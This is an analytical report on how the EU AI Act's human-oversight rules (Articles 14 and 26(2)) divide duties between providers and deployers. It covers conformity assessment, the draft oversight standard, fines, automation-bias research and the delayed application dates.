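Judges are a good test of Article 26(2) because few professionals have more authority over their own decisions. In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks considers the responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases that judges would bring to overseeing decision support systems. Banks concludes that judges cannot handle this task alone by reviewing individual outputs, and proposes another way to involve them that would protect judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably.

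*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) similarly argues that judges should not bear sole responsibility, because they may lack full control over the systems. It recommends dedicated oversight bodies that help design and review judicial AI.

These conclusions suggest that authority over a decision is different from authority over a system. A judge can reject a recommendation in one case but may have no power to suspend the software for the whole court or make the supplier correct it. The same distinction applies to competence. Legal training helps a judge notice that a recommendation misapplies the law, but it is much less help with errors that show up only across many cases.

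Frequent disagreement with a system does not prove that oversight works. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. The judges were free to depart from the tool, which meant they could reject good recommendations as well as bad ones.

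Caseworkers in a benefits agency usually have less independence than judges and no more control over the software. The agency could let them check the highlighted evidence in each claim, and give a separate unit the data and the power to suspend the system if a pattern of errors appears. Article 26(2) allows this division because it refers to "natural persons" in the plural. But the article does not require it, and an agency may still try to meet the duty by assigning all oversight to the caseworkers.

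## Whether the oversight works and who checks it

Enqvist worried most that the 2021 proposal relied too much on providers to secure the infrastructure for oversight. The adopted Act still lets most providers certify their own oversight measures before they sell a system. Public authorities can examine those measures afterwards and fine the provider or the deployer. Enqvist did not make the judgements below about how far these rules address her worry.

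### The provider's own assessment

According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III carry out the conformity assessment through internal control. Those points include hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 43* confirms that this procedure involves no notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

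According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the high-risk requirements, and checks its design and development process. A vendor of benefits software therefore decides from its own documentation whether its product satisfies Article 14. The procedure does not require anyone to watch caseworkers use the product.

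When the European Union amended the Act in 2026, it noted that notified bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems among those in Annex III. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own legislation. Some of that legislation lets manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. The amended Article 43 allows this for products with high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has also applied standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's high-risk requirements. Manufacturers can't assess these products themselves under that option until a standard or specification on human oversight exists.

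The 2021 proposal divided the work in much the same way. On conformity assessment, the Act keeps most of the trust in providers that Enqvist questioned.

### The standard on human oversight

A detailed standard could limit that trust by specifying what a provider must examine. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the European standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI develop harmonised standards at the Commission's request.

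Providers cannot yet rely on a harmonised standard for Article 14, because the standard on human oversight is still a draft and a draft gives no presumption of conformity. The standard's number has also changed since February 2026, when *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German technical association VDE, described EN 18229-1 as a future standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. By May, the draft of Part 1 in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covered only logging. Human oversight is now the subject of Part 3, prEN 18229-3, where "pr" marks a draft. The German standards institute, DIN, published that draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists all three parts as under development, although EN 18286, a standard on quality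 management, is already out.

DIN's published table of contents is more specific than the Act on several points. It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring, which is relevant to Enqvist's question of when people must act. It has clauses on reaction time, overload, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically impossible. Another clause covers limits on residual risk where the deployer implements the measures. Depending on its final wording, that clause could stop a vendor from leaving its hardest problems to a customer's staff.

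Work on the standards is late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed it up (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), issued its own guideline on human oversight to help companies until the standards are ready.

On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the EU's AI standards are written (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If providers assess themselves against a standard, it matters who wrote it and whose interests they represented.

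### Authorities and fines

Market surveillance authorities can investigate a system once it is on the market. If the system is high-risk, they can require full access to the provider's documentation, according to the law firm Steptoe. Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through these authorities. For example, an equality body that suspected that benefits software was refusing too many single parents could request documents to see what the vendor had tested.

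The 2026 amendments also gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising some systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company or corporate group. That responsibility usually covers only the provider. If a large AI company sold an assistant based on its own language model to a benefits agency, the AI Office would examine the company's oversight measures and a national authority would examine the agency's overseers. The two must cooperate.

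artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* reproduces the amended rules on fines:

| Breach | Maximum fine in Article 99 |
|---|---|
| Provider's duties under Article 16, which include compliance with Article 14 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Deployer's duties under Article 26, which include appointing competent overseers | Same |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority's request | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
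| Duty to support AI literacy under Article 4 | No specific amount |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 | No specific amount |

For small and medium-sized companies the lower of the two amounts is the limit.

Article 4 therefore carries no fine of its own, but an employer that ignores it could still face a penalty. Article 99(1) requires member states to lay down penalties for "any infringement" of the Act. The AI Office may also fine the companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision, including those not listed in Article 99(4). Read literally, that includes Article 4. But a breach would be hard to show now that employers only have to take measures that support learning.

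Article 99(8) lets each member state decide to what extent its public authorities can be fined. A benefits agency that appoints an untrained overseer could therefore risk a fine in one country but not in another. The threat of a fine may do little to make oversight work in the public bodies that Enqvist studies.

### Who is responsible for automation bias

An authority has to establish a breach before it can fine anyone, which is especially difficult for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. The article requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but the bias arises at the deployer's workplace.

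The psychological research that Laux and Ruschemeier review links automation bias partly to the interface and the information on the screen, which the provider controls. It also links the bias to tiredness, workload, training, the complexity of the task and whether people must answer for the outcome, most of which depend on the deployer. An agency that halves the time staff have for each claim could cancel out the benefit of a well-designed warning, and the provider might never find out.

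Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that its requirements on competence, training and support should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers must also enable awareness of the bias where they control its causes. This reading, which they call plausible, would make the division of duties more sensible, but the text of Article 26 does not state this duty.

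They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as only a duty to notify and add a paragraph on automation bias to the manual. They think that is not enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, so the measures should make the bias less likely. Providers could also go too far in the other direction. If software constantly displays warnings that its results may be wrong, caseworkers might reject correct ones, and those errors would harm the agency and its claimants.

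Proving a failure is harder still, because awareness is a mental state. One wrong decision reveals little about it, since a caseworker might have made the same mistake without the software. A pattern over many decisions is better evidence. For example, a caseworker who approves a complicated refusal every few seconds probably isn't reading the files. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities and courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the information given to overseers or check the logs for signs of inattention.

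Even a pattern is ambiguous if nobody knows the right answer. In Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example, the provider considers a system fair if it selects each minority group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The system selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test. But if there are only ten women and ten men, the system selects three women and four men, and an overseer might reasonably see no discrimination. EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such thresholds. An investigator would struggle to tell whether the overseer deferred to the machine or made a sound judgement.

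Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, and preferably on human-AI interaction as a whole. A rule aimed only at automation bias would not cover people who distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are. Providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with the research and adjust their measures. The standards could include a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists had verified.

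They chose standards because they thought the Act itself was unlikely to change soon. The European Union amended it a year later but left Article 14 as it was. The draft standard now has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it, which suggests that its drafters want more than a warning in the manual. The standard may do less for the imbalance between providers and deployers. *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), on the website of Serbia's standards institute (ISS), gives the scope registered in March 2026. The standard is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so an agency that only uses a purchased system is outside its main audience.

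### Checklists and tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking oversight. With a checklist based on Article 14, an auditor checks whether the system has a stop button, whether the overseer has had training, and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. With an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and correct the decisions that need correcting.

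The checklist is cheap and familiar from other audits, but an organisation can tick every box while its overseers miss most errors. It is also hard to know when the list is complete, because an auditor could keep adding items, such as an overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

An empirical test measures what the Act is supposed to achieve. Langer and colleagues describe the expertise and labour it requires, but not its price. Someone with a background in psychology or human-computer interaction has to design and interpret the study, and a reliable answer often takes several studies. The results may not carry over from one workplace to another, so a vendor with forty customers would have forty workplaces to consider. An organisation might also have to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. A small company could find this unaffordable.

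Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by adding a test when a checklist gives no clear result. This would save money, but it would miss the worst case for a claimant, which is an agency that passes the checklist easily and so isn't tested, even though its overseers catch nothing. Testing a few agencies at random, or testing the systems that affect the most people, would be more likely to find such an agency.

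Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always justify its choice in hindsight as the best one possible. This is a practical form of Enqvist's worry, since a provider that both chooses the oversight measures and judges them can easily justify its choice this way.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

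EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes twelve common assumptions about oversight that its authors consider mistaken or too optimistic. They fall into three groups:

- **Technology:** the system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and it will hand unusual cases to a person.
- **People working with systems:** automation does not influence human judgement; a decision is not automated if a person supervises it; overseers have the authority and the controls to override the system; people and machines do better together; explanations improve oversight; oversight can make up for a system's defects.
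- **People:** overseers know what to do, are able to do it, and have intentions that fit the role.

The EDPS illustrates the assumption about controls with a case similar to that of the benefits agency. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The EDPS chose its cases to illustrate failures, so they are weak evidence of how often oversight fails. The Polish advisers also lacked most of what Article 26(2) now requires, so the case supports those requirements as much as it casts doubt on oversight.

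Experiments are better evidence of what people do with bad advice. The EDPS summarises one by Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, in which 1,400 professionals made human resources and lending decisions. Some saw AI recommendations and others did not. The researchers used two AI systems, one designed to mitigate bias. If human oversight corrected discrimination, participants should have followed the fair system more readily than the unfair one, but the researchers found no such tendency. Participants also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or only implied them.

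In a second experiment, published in *Radiology* in 2023 and also described by the EDPS, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too. Explanations don't necessarily help. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians who had to choose antidepressants, wrong recommendations with easily understood explanations made their choices less accurate. Under Article 14, overseers are expected to interpret outputs with the tools available, and this result suggests that a poor tool can make oversight worse.

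These findings weaken the case for any rule that relies on professional experience or awareness alone. They don't settle whether Article 26(2) will work, because none of the participants was an overseer appointed under that article, which does not yet apply. An agency could train its overseers for months on one system's known errors, give them fewer cases and protect them when they disagree with it, a combination the experiments did not test. The experiments also measured single decisions, whereas an overseer may have to find patterns in thousands of cases. But real overseers may do worse than study participants, because they do the same work every day and have targets to meet.

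### Hearing the person affected

Leiden University's *Human in the loop* presents the work of Melanie Fink, an associate professor of European law who wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a 2026 commentary on the Act. Fink distinguishes human roles that concern the output, the process and accountability. She thinks people are not very good at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy, but can be useful in the process by giving those affected the "ear" they are entitled to. She argues that oversight works best when an organisation defines its goals in advance and matches them to tasks that people do well.

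In the benefits agency, a claimant could explain to a caseworker that an apparent gap in her medical record was a hospital stay abroad. The software would not have that information, so the caseworker is useful even if the software is more accurate on average. An authority could also check this kind of oversight fairly easily by asking whether claimants can reach someone who has time to listen and the power to change the decision.

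The argument doesn't justify every form of oversight. Article 14 aims to reduce risks and doesn't expressly require anyone to hear the claimant. A caseworker who listens may still trust the software more than the claimant. Hearings also help only those who come forward, and single parents may never suspect that the software refuses them slightly too often. Fink herself warns against using a human in the loop as an excuse to reduce other safeguards. The agency would still need reliable software and someone to monitor its overall results.

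### When evidence from practice will arrive

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, they apply to those systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Union said the delay was needed because standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

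Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation by August 2028. These must reflect Article 14 but need not reflect Article 26, so the duty to appoint competent overseers will not automatically carry over.

The high-risk rules cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption applies to a whole type and model, so a vendor can keep selling new copies of an unchanged hiring tool. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A benefits agency that starts using a new system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before Articles 14 and 26 apply.

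As a result, no authority has yet enforced either article, and no court has decided what "effective" oversight or "necessary" competence means. Researchers also cannot yet study overseers working under a binding Article 26(2). The first evidence will come mainly from new or redesigned systems, which may be easier to oversee than the old ones.

Data protection law may provide some answers sooner. Laux and Ruschemeier read the Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores to mean that a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on an earlier automated result, even when the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise. A deployer could therefore comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under data protection law. Claimants can already bring such cases, and the judgments will show how closely courts examine what a human reviewer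 did.
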